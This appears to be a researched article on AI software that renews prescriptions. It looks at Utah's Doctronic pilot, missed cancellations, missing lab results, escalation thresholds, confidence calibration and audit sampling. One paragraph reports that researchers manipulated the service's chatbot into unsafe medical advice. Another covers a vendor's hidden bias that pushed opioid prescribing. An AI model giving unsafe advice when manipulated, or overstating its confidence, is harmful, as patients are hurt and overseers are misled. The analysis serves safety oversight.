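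Adrienne Allen and Thomas Sequist studied how often pharmacies dispensed drugs that a large Massachusetts group practice had discontinued. They looked at long-term drugs that can do harm when misused, including blood thinners and treatments for blood pressure, diabetes and cholesterol. ACP Internist's *'Discontinued' medications a problem when using EHRs* (2013) reports that pharmacies dispensed 1,218 of 83,902 discontinued medicines (1.5%) at least once in the following 12 months. In HealthDay's *Discontinued Meds May Still Get Dispensed*, Sequist said that 12% of those caused some degree of potential harm, ranging from low blood pressure and possible allergic reactions to nausea. That is fewer than two in every thousand discontinued drugs, but the total adds up across millions of prescriptions.

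Other studies have found higher rates. *CancelRx case study* cites a 2003 study in which patients later received 5% of the drugs their clinicians had stopped. Pitts, Olson and colleagues (2023) found a rate of 8.0% at the start of their study, *Pharmacy e-Prescription Dispensing Before and After CancelRx Implementation*. They counted every sale from one minute to six months after a drug was stopped, so their figure may include patients who were already on their way to the pharmacy.

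Electronic cancellation messages, known as CancelRx, close much of this gap. *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* describes how prescriptions were cancelled without them at UW Health, an academic health system in Wisconsin. A prescriber who stopped a drug could phone or fax the pharmacy, add a note to another prescription or ask clinic staff to pass on the message, but did not have to do any of these. Pharmacy staff then had to find the right prescription and close it. With CancelRx, the record system sends the message by default when the prescriber stops the drug. Patient Safety Solutions reports a study in which successful cancellations rose from about 34% to 93% after clinics introduced the messages. Pitts and colleagues found that the share of stopped drugs that pharmacies still sold fell from 8.0% to 1.4%.

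About 14% of the stopped prescriptions in that study still produced no cancellation message. The messages can also cancel prescriptions that patients still need. Researchers checked 49 prescriptions that clinicians had reordered soon after a cancellation and found that 10 might have been cancelled by accident, as Patient Safety Solutions notes. A patient with high blood pressure who loses a prescription this way may go without treatment until someone notices.

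A cancellation message protects less against a mistaken renewal than against a mistaken refill, because it closes the old prescription at the pharmacy but a renewal creates a new one. Suppose a clinician stops a patient's amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, because it has made their ankles swell. The patient may still have a bottle with a readable label, and the pharmacy's record still shows months of regular supplies. Software that relies only on the label and that record could restart the drug.

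In Utah, this would usually happen only if the patient had forgotten the clinician's instruction or never understood it, because Doctronic acts only when a patient asks. The interview might also bring up the swollen ankles. A clinic system that answered pharmacies' automatic requests without review would lack both protections. The pharmacy's software would request more amlodipine because the last supply had run out, and the clinic's software would approve it because the patient had always collected the drug on time. If the pharmacy delivers automatically, regular deliveries don't even show that the patient takes the tablets.

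### Deliveries that nobody asked for

Medicare, the US government's insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, restricted automatic delivery because of complaints. Pharmacists had told officials that patients were handing in large quantities of unused and expired medicine, usually from automated refill services, according to HME News' *CMS changes rule to combat mail-order waste*. The report came from an association of community pharmacies, which compete with mail-order services, and did not include a count. The complaint is still plausible, because a pharmacy that sends tablets on a schedule may not learn that a patient has stopped taking them.

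From January 2014, Medicare's drug plans had to make sure that pharmacies obtained a patient's consent before each delivery the patient had not requested. The rule covered new prescriptions as well as refills. Larrick (2014), in *Reauthorization of Automatic Delivery Exceptions for 2015*, explains that contacting patients first let them check the drug, strength and amount, and cancel or delay the order before the pharmacy billed it. Medicare did not accept a message saying that the drugs would arrive unless the patient objected. A patient who was in hospital or missed the message would then have counted as consenting.

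Plans could apply for exceptions on the condition that they refunded patients for unwanted deliveries, asked patients at least once a year whether they wished to continue, and stopped automatic deliveries when they learned that a patient had entered a skilled nursing facility or chosen hospice care. Patients' medicines often change at such times, and a delivery schedule set months earlier can't reflect those changes.

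Medicare later relaxed the rule. From 2020, plans could offer automatic refills after the first supply if they sent two reminders with a chance to opt out before the first automatic shipment, according to RISE Health's *New plan flexibility for Medicare Advantage brings opportunities for supplemental benefits*. Patients no longer had to consent every year. This makes patients less likely to run out of medicine because they missed a phone call, but plans can again ship refills to people who never responded.

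Even under the stricter rule, patients were asked only whether they wanted the drug. Asking for consent works best to prevent surplus deliveries and catch changes the patient knows about, but it does little to catch problems that only a blood test or a clinician's note would reveal.

### The cabinet override at Vanderbilt

Some systems that include a review step also let users bypass it. In an emergency, waiting for a pharmacist's check can be more dangerous than skipping it, so nurses in US hospitals can override the lock on an automated cabinet and take certain drugs immediately.

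In December 2017, a 75-year-old woman at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville was anxious about an upcoming scan, and a physician ordered midazolam, a sedative sold as Versed. A pharmacist approved the order within minutes. A nurse typed "VE" for Versed into a medication cabinet, but the cabinet listed drugs by their generic names. When she did not find Versed among the patient's drugs, she used the override, which opened a longer list. She searched for "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing.

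The nurse missed several signs of the mistake. Midazolam comes as a liquid, but vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed with liquid first, and the vial carried a warning that it contained a paralysing drug. The imaging area had no barcode reader to compare the vial with the order. The nurse injected the drug and left, and nobody monitored the patient's breathing. Staff later found the patient unresponsive, and she died the next day. In 2022, a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

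The pharmacist had checked a different drug from the one the nurse took out, so the check did not protect the patient. The same kind of error could happen in a renewal service if a physician approved one version of a request and the software sent another, for example because the patient had changed the pharmacy or the quantity in the meantime.

Staff also used the override outside emergencies. The nurse told the state nursing board that they used it every day, partly because of delays after the hospital changed its record system. Evidence at the hearing showed at least 20 overrides in this patient's care over three days. One patient's care during a software change can't establish a normal rate, but it shows how a process meant for exceptions can become routine when the ordinary one is slow. A person chose the vecuronium and made the fatal mistake, but the cabinet released a dangerous drug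 for which the patient had no order.

Patients and staff who use a renewal service could develop the same habit. If requests that need a physician take two days and automatic ones take two minutes, they have a reason to choose answers that avoid the wait.

### Results that never reach the software

*When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, an article by Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues in JAMA Internal Medicine (August 2026), makes a more basic criticism of escalation rules, in a central sentence quoted by Nonalgorithmic: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Jaiswal and colleagues, whose institutions include MIT, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, note that public materials do not show that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. They also argue that automated renewal makes it harder to say who is responsible for a mistake.

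An escalation rule for metformin, for example, would depend on how well the kidneys filter the blood. The usual measure is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which laboratories calculate from a blood test. People with an eGFR below 30 should not take metformin, because it can build up and, in rare cases, lead to a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The rule would therefore be:

escalate if eGFR < 30

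If the software has no eGFR, it cannot apply the rule. It can then escalate the request, ask the patient, or go ahead with the rules it can apply. Going ahead is the dangerous option because the record of the decision will show that no rule failed.

Suppose a patient's eGFR has fallen from 65 to 28 over 18 months. A hospital laboratory recorded the latest result, but the patient has not heard about it and feels well. The patient truthfully tells the software that the metformin works, they have no side effects and they had a blood test this year. The photo of the bottle matches the dispensing record. Nothing conflicts, so the software renews the drug for 90 days. At the next request, the patient may give the same answers even if their kidney function has fallen further.

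The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists other facts, besides kidney function, that a full health record may contain and a patient may not mention. One is a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant, which can trigger mania. Others are a recent pregnancy in a patient whose medicine can harm a fetus, a slow heart rate measured at a visit, and a reaction after a single dose. A clinician may also have noted a suspicion that the patient is passing the medicine on to others, which the patient has reason to leave out.

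Software can ask about tests, as Doctronic's does, and escalate when they are missing, but patients can report only what they have learned and remember, and the metformin patient does not know the result. Patients who agree to share their records could supply some of the missing information.

A hurried clinician who doesn't open the chart would miss the result too. But a clinic can still find the patient later by searching its records for everyone who takes metformin and has a low eGFR, which a service without laboratory results can't do.

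### One fault, many patients

A wrong rule in renewal software affects every patient the rule applies to. By contrast, if 500 clinicians handle 100,000 renewals and get 1% of them wrong, the 1,000 errors are scattered across many drugs.

Now suppose software handles the same requests and makes only 500 scattered errors, but one of its rules has the wrong kidney limit for a drug that accounts for 4% of requests. If one in ten of those 4,000 requests should have failed the correct limit, the rule produces 400 more unsafe renewals. The software's total of 900 errors is still lower than the clinicians' 1,000, but almost half of its errors affect patients with weak kidneys who take that drug, and these patients would have been safer with the clinicians.

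This doesn't show up in an overall error rate, and a small trial may miss it. In a random sample of 250 renewals, reviewers would find one of these 400 cases on average, with a 37% chance of finding none. A reviewer who finds one may take it for an isolated mistake.

Once someone finds the fault, the developer can correct the software's rule for everyone, which is faster than correcting 500 clinicians. The developer can also search the decision records for patients who need a call.

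A single software setting can affect prescribing by many physicians. Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, studied US physicians who used electronic record systems from different companies. From 2016 to spring 2019, one company secretly included a decision-support function that promoted extended-release opioids. Its users' opioid prescribing rose relative to other physicians' and remained higher after the company removed the function.

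The company built in that bias on purpose, so the case does not show how often accidental faults occur, but the bias's effect on prescribing did not depend on the motive. Physicians still signed every prescription. Their review did not prevent the increase, probably because each prescription could look reasonable on its own and the change was visible only across many patients. The effect outlasted the function, which suggests that a biased system can also change clinicians' habits. End-to-end software would not leave a reviewer with such habits, but it would also remove the physician who could refuse a prescription.

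Faults can also be accidental. In 2016, the UK's medicines regulator announced an investigation into a heart disease risk calculator in SystmOne, a record system used by many general practices in England. The calculator had given some patients the wrong score. Doctors use this score to help decide who should be offered a statin, so one programming fault could influence treatment decisions at many practices.

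The same error can also repeat within one patient's treatment. *Factors contributing to medication safety incidents observed by community pharmacists* includes reports about automated dose dispensing, in which a machine packs a patient's tablets according to when they should take them. One patient received twice the right dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, for two months because the medication list contained an old dose. Another took the stomach drug pantoprazole for two years, although it was meant only for use during a course of steroids. Pharmacists noticed some problems in time, including a missing epilepsy drug, by comparing the prescription with the medication list.

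### Wrong identity, untrue answers and duplicate supplies

A renewal service also has to deal with false requests. In the simplest case, a person uses someone else's account or bottle. Doctronic's identity check and comparison of names make this harder, but they can't show who answers the questions afterwards. A son who manages his mother's medicines may answer for her in good faith without knowing that she has been dizzy for a week.

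Patients may also give untrue answers. Someone who wants to avoid an appointment may play down a side effect, especially after learning that mentioning it causes a delay. Patients do this with clinicians too, but a clinician may have last month's notes or notice that the patient is short of breath. Software that relies mostly on the interview has less to compare the answers with. Patients with a problem to hide are also the most tempted to mislead, so false answers will be more common among unsafe requests than safe ones.

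In March 2026, outside security researchers reported that they had misled Doctronic's public chatbot into giving unsafe medical advice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the risk to typical users and that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* adds that some of the pilot's safeguards are separate from the public chatbot, so the finding does not show that the researchers could have obtained a prescription. The state's reply is fairly convincing about drugs people seek to misuse, since the service does not offer them. It is less reassuring about patients who shade the truth to keep getting a blood pressure drug, because such patients are typical users of the service.

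A patient can receive duplicate supplies without being dishonest. They may ask their clinic for a renewal, hear nothing for two days and then use Doctronic. If both requests succeed, two pharmacies may each prepare 90 days of tablets. The software checks earlier prescriptions, but it can miss one that the clinic issues an hour later, and the agreement does not require Doctronic to tell the clinic about its renewal. Insurers usually reject a second supply that comes too early, but this check does not apply if the patient pays cash.

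Most duplicate prescriptions probably just waste tablets. They become dangerous when the bottles look different, perhaps because one carries a brand name, and the patient takes both. They also make it harder to stop a drug later. UW–Madison's *Health tool significantly reduces medication over prescription improving patient safety* quotes a researcher who points out that a patient can have several prescriptions on file in several places. A clinician who cancels one may not know that another exists.

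### What better models can fix

More capable models should reduce errors in reading and reasoning. They can read a worn label, detect contradictions in a patient's answers and generate better follow-up questions. They can also use information that older software ignores. For instance, some prescribers have put instructions to stop one drug in the free text of a prescription for another. In *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions*, Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues (2018) searched 1.4 million prescriptions for such instructions using a list of key terms that they had to refine repeatedly. A good language model could recognize most of them without such a list, provided it received the text.

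Even a better model can't use information it never receives, such as a laboratory result held in another system or a stop order that nobody sent. Suppose 300 of 10,000 renewal requests are unsafe. The software has the information needed to detect the problem in 200 of them, but the other 100 can be identified only from a laboratory result it doesn't have. A model that catches half of the detectable problems leaves 200 unsafe renewals, and one that catches 95% leaves 110. A model that catches all of them still leaves 100, unless it escalates requests when the laboratory result is missing.

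A capable model is more likely to detect that an important result is missing. But it can't identify which patients have the hidden problem, so it would have to escalate many safe requests to find the unsafe ones. At the Mayo Clinic practices described earlier, 54% of requests for blood pressure drugs came from patients whose monitoring was not fully up to date. Software that escalated all such requests would leave clinicians with more than half of the requests for these drugs. With access to the records, it could clear the patients whose results exist elsewhere and prompt the rest to have a test.

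A more capable model is harder to mislead with a false request and may notice an implausible story, but better image software also makes it easier to produce a convincing picture of a label. Neither change makes much difference when a patient calmly denies having side effects.

Shared faults should become rarer as models improve, but each one could affect more people, because a service that works well will attract more patients and may get permission to handle more drugs. If several companies build on the same model, their software may also miss the same problems, so one company's software would be a poor check on another's.

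## Which safeguards can replace review of each request?

A careful reviewer with the chart open can notice a stopped drug, an old kidney test and an implausible answer within a few minutes. Without this reviewer, software needs a separate safeguard against each problem. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, calls the safeguards in Utah's pilot meaningful. According to TechRepublic, it also found that evidence from before the launch was limited and that independent evaluation was needed. Most research on such safeguards comes from systems that also kept a clinician involved, so it is hard to tell how many errors each safeguard would stop on its own.

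### Identity and a current prescription

A service has to establish who is asking before it considers a request. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires an identity check at IAL2, a level in US federal standards that requires evidence that the identity is real and belongs to the applicant. This stops strangers from ordering in a patient's name, but a carer may still answer the questions. The service could ask whether a carer is answering, and escalate the request if the carer doesn't know how the patient has been.

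The service then has to confirm that the prescription is current. A stopped drug can look current on both the label and the dispensing record, so two easily added checks would help. The software can ask whether anyone has told the patient to stop the drug or change the dose, and it can escalate the request if the last supply should have run out months ago.

Neither addition protects a patient who misunderstood an instruction last week. To protect that patient, the service would need to receive the clinic's cancellation messages so that it could escalate any request for a recently cancelled drug.

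### Limits outside the language model

An eligible-drug list keeps the most dangerous drugs out of the system even when the software makes an error. Limits on dose, quantity and number of renewals give similar protection for the remaining drugs. Developers should write these limits in ordinary program code, outside the language model. If the model misreads 10 mg of lisinopril as 40 mg, the code can compare the draft order with the last dispensed dose and block it. The code should check the final message just before it goes to the pharmacy, because a correct decision can still produce a wrong order.

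The limit on renewals should count every supply since the patient last saw a clinician, whoever prescribed it. Otherwise, a patient could use up one company's allowance and move on to the next. Limiting each supply to 30 tablets instead of 90 means a patient takes fewer doses of a wrong drug before the next check, but has to make three times as many requests and has more chances to run out.

In their editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026) argue for sorting medication decisions by clinical risk. They want a pharmacist explicitly involved when AI would start a treatment, change a dose, choose an antibiotic, substitute a drug or stop one. Renewing the same drug at the same dose seems to fall outside these decisions. But refusing to renew a drug amounts to stopping it, so by their reasoning the software should pass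 doubtful requests to a person instead of rejecting them.

### Missing and outdated results

The metformin rule described earlier, which escalates a request if the patient's kidney function (eGFR) is below 30, does nothing when the software has no result. Turning the rule around solves the problem:

renew only if eGFR ≥ 30 and the test is less than 12 months old

With the rule written this way, a missing or outdated test result blocks automatic renewal. This small change is probably one of the most useful safeguards, because it works without the software having to detect a problem. The result should come from a laboratory or a health record, since a patient's statement that the blood tests were fine doesn't include a number or a date.

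Overdue monitoring is so common that escalating every request from an overdue patient would fill the clinicians' queues again. Often the test result exists but is in another system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes in its memorandum that 78% of US office-based physicians used certified electronic records in 2021, but that their systems still don't exchange information smoothly. For patients who really are overdue, the service could offer a short supply and a blood test, if clinicians have approved this option for the drug in advance.

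### Interaction checks by fixed rules

Interaction checks also work better as fixed rules than as judgements by the language model. A model may give different answers to the same question, and a persistent user may get it to change a correct one. A fixed rule avoids both problems, and developers can test it on every pair of drugs on the list.

*Artificial intelligence-based internet hospital pharmacy services in China* describes such a system, which began in September 2020. The hospital took its rules from drug labels, clinical guidelines and prescribing law. The software blocked prescriptions for drugs the patient should not take at all. It issued warnings for overdoses, interactions, duplicate drugs and missing diagnoses. A pharmacist then reviewed the prescription, and staff checked it again when they dispensed it. Before launch, the hospital required every prescription that the software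 approved in testing to be acceptable. This standard is strict, but its value depends on how many prescriptions the hospital tested.

Without a pharmacist checking each request, the same system would need different settings. A clinician can quickly dismiss a trivial warning, but an end-to-end system has to either ignore it or escalate the case. Since clinicians consider most interaction alerts insignificant, escalating all of them would send many safe requests to a person. Developers therefore have to decide in advance which interactions warrant escalation. The rules also depend on a complete list of the patient's medicines, but a dispensing record won't show ibuprofen bought at a supermarket.

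### When is it worth asking a clinician?

Fixed rules can't cover every doubt. For the remaining requests, the software has to estimate how likely the renewal is to be wrong and decide whether that justifies a clinician's time. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the renewal is wrong
- *H* is the average harm from a wrong renewal
- *d* is the share of wrong renewals that a reviewer catches
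- *c* is the cost of a review, including any harm from the delay

If the software acts alone, the expected cost is *pH*. If a clinician reviews the case, the cost is *c* plus the harm from the errors that the clinician misses, which is (1 − *d*)*pH*. Acting alone is better when

pH < c + (1 − d)pH

Subtracting (1 − *d*)*pH* from both sides leaves *dpH* < *c*, so the rule is:

act alone if p < c ÷ (dH)

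Suppose a wrong renewal does 1,000 units of harm on average, a review imposes a burden of 5 units, and reviewers catch 60% of errors. Review is then worthwhile when the chance that a renewal is wrong exceeds 5 ÷ (0.6 × 1,000), or about 0.8%.

| Chance that the renewal is wrong | Expected cost if software acts alone | Expected cost with review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 0.5% | 5.0 | 7.0 |
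| 0.83% | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 2% | 20.0 | 13.0 |
| 5% | 50.0 | 25.0 |

The numbers are illustrative, but 0.8% is a demanding threshold. In Utah, physicians flagged perhaps 2% of Doctronic's renewals as unsafe. Even if only half of those were wrong, the average error rate would be about 1%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold should differ between drugs. If a wrong renewal of a blood thinner does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.08%, and almost every request would need a clinician. For an inhaler, a delay can send the patient to hospital. If that risk raises the burden of review from 5 to 15 units, the threshold rises to 2.5%.

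The formula also implies that the software should do more alone when reviewers catch fewer errors. If reviewers catch only 5% of errors, the threshold rises to 10%, so the software should act alone on renewals with up to a 10% chance of being wrong. This is correct if the only options are acting alone and asking a reviewer, because review that rarely catches errors wastes time. But if the software and the reviewer are missing the same kidney test, the reviewer will catch very little, and ordering the test is better than either option.

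### Why a confidence score can mislead

The escalation rule depends on *p*, which the software has to estimate. The software is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If well-calibrated software gives each of 1,000 renewals a 0.5% chance of being wrong, about five of them will be wrong. Letting the software act alone then results in 5,000 units of harm, compared with 7,000 if clinicians review them all.

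Suppose that 3% of the same renewals are wrong. The software still reports an error rate of 0.5%, so it still acts alone, but the harm is 30,000 units. Review would have reduced the total to 17,000. No individual case looks unusual, because the software gives them all high confidence scores. LaRocco and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to be overconfident, and a 2021 review that found four widely cited medical models had no way to withhold an answer.

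Confidence scores can also be well calibrated on average and still fail to identify the patients who need review. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 patients have recent blood tests and a 0.1% chance of a wrong renewal, while the other 100 have no recent test and a 4.1% chance. About five renewals will be wrong in total, so software that reports a 0.5% chance for everyone is perfectly calibrated overall. But its scores don't distinguish the 100 patients without a recent test, all of whom it should escalate. This is a reason to keep the fixed rule about missing results even if the confidence scores seem excellent.

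Low probabilities are also hard to check. Confirming that the true error rate is below 0.8% requires about 360 renewals in a row without an error. A system with a true rate of 0.5% meets that limit but would pass the test only about one time in six.

### What prescribers say they want

LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 US prescribers when AI should escalate and what it should show when it does. Support for letting AI prescribe without sign-off was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, but even for these it fell to 14% if the patient had complex conditions. More than 83% opposed this for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs.

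Two thirds of respondents (67.4%) said they would not permit AI to prescribe without a mechanism that passes low-confidence cases to a clinician. They would not necessarily permit it with one, since few respondents supported AI prescribing at all. Respondents also rated two systems against one that never escalates cases, on a scale where 3 meant "about the same". For patient safety, the "calibrated" system scored 3.71 and the "uncalibrated" one scored 2.06.

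This second result is hard to interpret because the survey defined calibrated escalation as halting when confidence falls below a threshold, which describes escalation but not calibration. Respondents may have assumed that the uncalibrated system had no working escalation, or may have disliked the word "uncalibrated". The survey is good evidence that prescribers want doubtful cases sent to them, but weak evidence about how much they value accurate confidence scores.

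The survey then described two reasons for low confidence, and 59.8% of respondents said these called for fundamentally different reviews.

| What the clinician should see | Several drugs are reasonable choices | The software has seen few similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues want the software to make no suggestion for unfamiliar kinds of patient, but fewer than half of the respondents chose this option. In renewals, a third situation is probably more common, in which the software has enough information about the drug but lacks a fact about the patient. The most useful message is something like "no kidney test since May 2025". *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization* proposes a similar signal, which prompts the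 clinician to look for missing information before acting on a recommendation.

Only 5.3% of respondents thought the AI company should set the threshold, while 59.5% preferred a regulator, an independent clinical board or another oversight body. The formula supports their caution, because a company that pays for reviews but bears only part of the harm would save money by setting the threshold too high.

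Respondents also rated how responsible each party would be if an AI's new prescription caused a serious reaction. On average, they held the company, regulator and health system more responsible than the clinician and patient. But they gave the patient very low ratings, so the average for individuals understates how responsible they held the clinician. When the software had escalated the case and the clinician had agreed with the software, the gap between organisations and individuals was smallest if the software had reported low confidence.

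Most respondents to the American survey worked in one university hospital system, and fewer than one in ten were in family medicine, which handles much of the renewal work. LaRocco and colleagues also suspect that critics of AI were more likely to respond. In the Chinese survey by Zhang and colleagues, 78% of physicians expected to be ready for AI prescribing within five years, and 74% considered treatment covered by standard guidelines a good starting point. The surveys don't necessarily conflict, because the American one asked about prescribing without sign-off, while most of the Chinese physicians seemed to want to make the final decision.

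### The pharmacist

After the software approves a renewal, the pharmacist is the next person who can stop it. One argument in Drug Topics (2026) is that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, while Doctronic's system can't. A pharmacist may also notice that the patient is short of breath or buying ibuprofen. These observations are valuable because they aren't in the data the software used.

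This protection depends on a conversation with the patient, so it is lost if the tablets arrive by post or a relative collects them, and it is weak if the pharmacist has a long queue. A conversation also can't reveal a laboratory result that neither the patient nor the pharmacist knows. Even with full case descriptions, the hospital pharmacists in the Singapore experiment missed more than half of the planted problems when they worked alone.

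If the AI label on Doctronic's renewals also listed the date of the patient's last blood test, or showed that there was none, the pharmacist would know what to ask. Pharmacies could measure blood pressure before supplying certain drugs, but someone would have to pay them for the time.

### Telling the usual clinician

The usual clinician often knows why a prescription had an end date, so a message to that clinician could catch problems that neither the software nor the pharmacist can detect, such as a drug stopped at the last visit. The message would also keep the clinic's medication list up to date and help prevent duplicate supplies. One respondent in the survey by LaRocco and colleagues worried that clinicians who no longer receive refill requests would lose track of which patients are due for follow-up.

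Doctronic's agreement does not require such a message. It also exempts the software from Utah's requirement that telehealth providers create medical records and make them available to patients. A patient might then have little besides the new bottle to show their own clinic.

The message is more useful if the clinician has time to act on it. When a patient still has a week of tablets, the service could wait two days before sending the renewal to the pharmacy. If 40% of clinicians read the message in time and 60% of those notice an error, the delay stops 24% of wrong renewals. That is well below the 60% that review catches in this example, but the delay does the patient no harm as long as they don't run out. Patients with only a day or two of tablets left should not have to wait.

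The high acceptance that Chen and Gale report from the transplant trial is a poor guide to these percentages, because a specialist treating a transplant patient in hospital is far more likely to look at a message than a family doctor with a full inbox. A message would not protect patients who have no regular clinician. Others might not want their clinic to know, so the service would need their consent.

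### Logs

A log can't stop a wrong renewal, but it can help people find out what happened and who else may be affected. Doctronic must log every decision point and make the log available for review. To be useful, a log should contain the data the software used, their source and date, the version of each rule and model, and the exact message sent to the pharmacy.

The log should also distinguish "passed" from "not checked". If the metformin patient's log shows only that no rule failed, a later reader can't tell that the software never had a kidney result. With separate entries, the company could find in seconds every metformin renewal that lacked a kidney test. A language model's written explanation is a less reliable record of what was checked, because it may not match how the model reached its answer.

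### How many cases should someone check?

Retrospective review is meant to reveal faults that the other safeguards missed. Suppose a service issues ten faulty renewals a month and reviewers check a random 10% of all cases. Each faulty renewal has a 90% chance of escaping the check, so the chance that at least one of the ten is in the sample is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If reviewers check a random 5% of requests, the chance that they see at least one of any ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Doctronic's agreement allows any share from 5% to 10% in its final phase, and checking 10% would raise that chance to 65%.

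These figures assume that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise 60%, the chances fall to 46% and 26%. The 5% check would then take almost four months on average to find one faulty renewal, by which time the service would have issued nearly 40. Reviewers need at least two cases to see a pattern, and even if they recognise every fault, a 10% check has only a 26% chance of including two or more faulty renewals in a month.

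Reviewers can catch more errors by checking the cases where errors are more likely. Suppose the service in the example issues 2,000 renewals a month, so a 10% check covers 200. Suppose also that simple criteria, such as no recent blood test or a first request from a new patient, pick out 200 renewals that include six of the ten faulty ones.

| How reviewers choose 200 cases | Faulty renewals in the sample, on average | Main weakness |
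|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.0 | Finds few errors |
| All 200 higher-risk cases | 6.0 | Never looks at the other 1,800 |
| 150 higher-risk and 50 random other cases | 4.6 | Finds little among the other 1,800 |

The mixed sample is probably the best choice. Its random part is small, but over several months it can reveal a kind of error that nobody thought to look for. It also helps reviewers estimate the overall error rate. If they checked only higher-risk cases, they would find errors in 3% of them and might overestimate the overall rate sixfold.

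TechRepublic reports that Legion Health's agreement combines continued sampling with audits after incidents. An incident is a good reason to review similar cases, but a slow rise in a patient's potassium may not cause one until it is too late to prevent harm. Doctronic's automated review covers every conversation, including those that sampling would miss, but it can't detect a blood test that was never mentioned in the conversation.

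### A rule for stopping

Reviewers need to know how many errors are too many. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, but the agreement doesn't set a number of errors at which it must do so. Without an agreed number, the decision becomes an argument between people who already support or oppose the programme. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* covers the dispute over the medical board's call for a suspension, in which neither side could point to an agreed error limit.

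A stop rule could have two parts. The first would pause automatic renewal of a drug after a single serious event, such as a renewal for a patient who had reported a dangerous side effect, until someone understood the cause. The second would return the service to pre-issue review if the error rate seemed too high. For example, reviewers could check 100 random renewals a month, with four or more errors triggering the rule. If the true error rate is 0.8%, the rule will trigger by chance in about 10% of years. If the rate rises to 5%, the rule has a 74% chance of triggering in the first month and a 93% chance within two.

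A smaller rise is much harder to detect. At an error rate of 2%, this rule has only a 14% chance of triggering in a given month. Reviewers should therefore also add up the errors over six months or a year, and keep separate totals for each drug group.

Performance can change even if nobody changes the software, for instance because a new advertisement attracts older patients. Researchers call this drift. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) examined 49 studies of medical AI agents published up to June 2025 and found that about 98% had no method for detecting or correcting drift. Most of these agents were research projects, which may have needed such a method less than a service that runs for years.

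A company needs a plan for stopping automated renewals, as the insulin pump recall showed. If the service shuts down, patients run out of medicine. It is safer to go back to having clinicians review each request before issuing a renewal, but then clinicians have to be available. Reviewing 2,000 renewals a month at 2.8 minutes each would take about 93 hours. A company that has dismissed its reviewers can't do this, so a regulator should require companies to keep some on call.

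Who makes the decision also matters. Perrone reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the Utah programme. The board may recognise software faults well, but deciding whether four wrong renewals of a heart drug are alarming also takes clinical knowledge.

### Evidence for more or less autonomy

Cheng and Cheng suggest that when people repeatedly approve the same kind of action, it may be safe to automate it, and that frequent overrides may call for tighter limits. The advice on overrides is sound, but automating an action because people repeatedly approve it is risky in medicine unless the reviewers have also caught planted errors during the same period.

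Software can also pass a numerical test when its true disagreement rate is above the limit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set a limit of 4 disagreements in 250 for Legion Health's first phase. Software with a true disagreement rate of 2% would meet that limit 44% of the time, and software with a rate of 3% would meet it about one time in eight. The second phase is stricter, but nine disagreements in 1,000 are still compatible with a true rate of about 1.6%.

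Using the illustrative threshold of 0.8%, a stricter set of conditions might look like this:

| Proposed change | Evidence needed first | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue renewals before review, but check every one afterwards | At most 3 wrong in 1,000, according to independent physicians with the full record | A serious event, or an error rate clearly above 0.8% |
| Check only a sample | The same result without prior review, and overdue tests completed about as often as in ordinary care | Four or more errors in a monthly sample of 100, or a high total over several months |
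| Add a drug group | Separate results for that group | The same limits, applied to that group |
| Install a new version of the software | A repeat of earlier test cases, including planted errors | A worse result than the old version |

Software with a true error rate of 0.83% would have about a 3% chance of meeting the first condition, compared with 86% for software with a rate of 0.2%. But if each of Doctronic's nine drug classes needed 1,000 renewals, the company would take more than a decade to complete all 9,000 at the pace of its first nine months.

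Researchers could fill much of this gap with old requests from ordinary clinics. They could give the software thousands of these cases, hide the parts of the record that it would not normally see, and compare its decisions with those of physicians who have the whole chart. Without putting patients at risk, this would show how many unsafe renewals result from missing information. It could not show how patients answer questions when a quick renewal depends on the answer, so the service would still need a closely monitored trial with real patients.

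Good results with renewals would not justify every further expansion of automation. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that other prescriptions, such as those for strep throat and recurrent urinary tract infections, are also low-risk and follow a protocol. But prescribing an antibiotic for a sore throat requires a new diagnosis, and thousands of safe lisinopril renewals would provide almost no evidence that the software can make that diagnosis.

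## Who authorises each design, and who is liable for its errors?

In the US, software that advises a clinician can often be sold without FDA review, as long as the clinician can check the reasons for its advice. Software that doses a patient from sensor readings is a medical device, and the FDA has to authorise it. Software that renews prescriptions on its own does a job that state laws reserve for licensed people, and it probably also counts as a medical device. Utah's waiver for Doctronic covers only state rules, because a state can't waive federal ones.

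### The FDA's test for decision support

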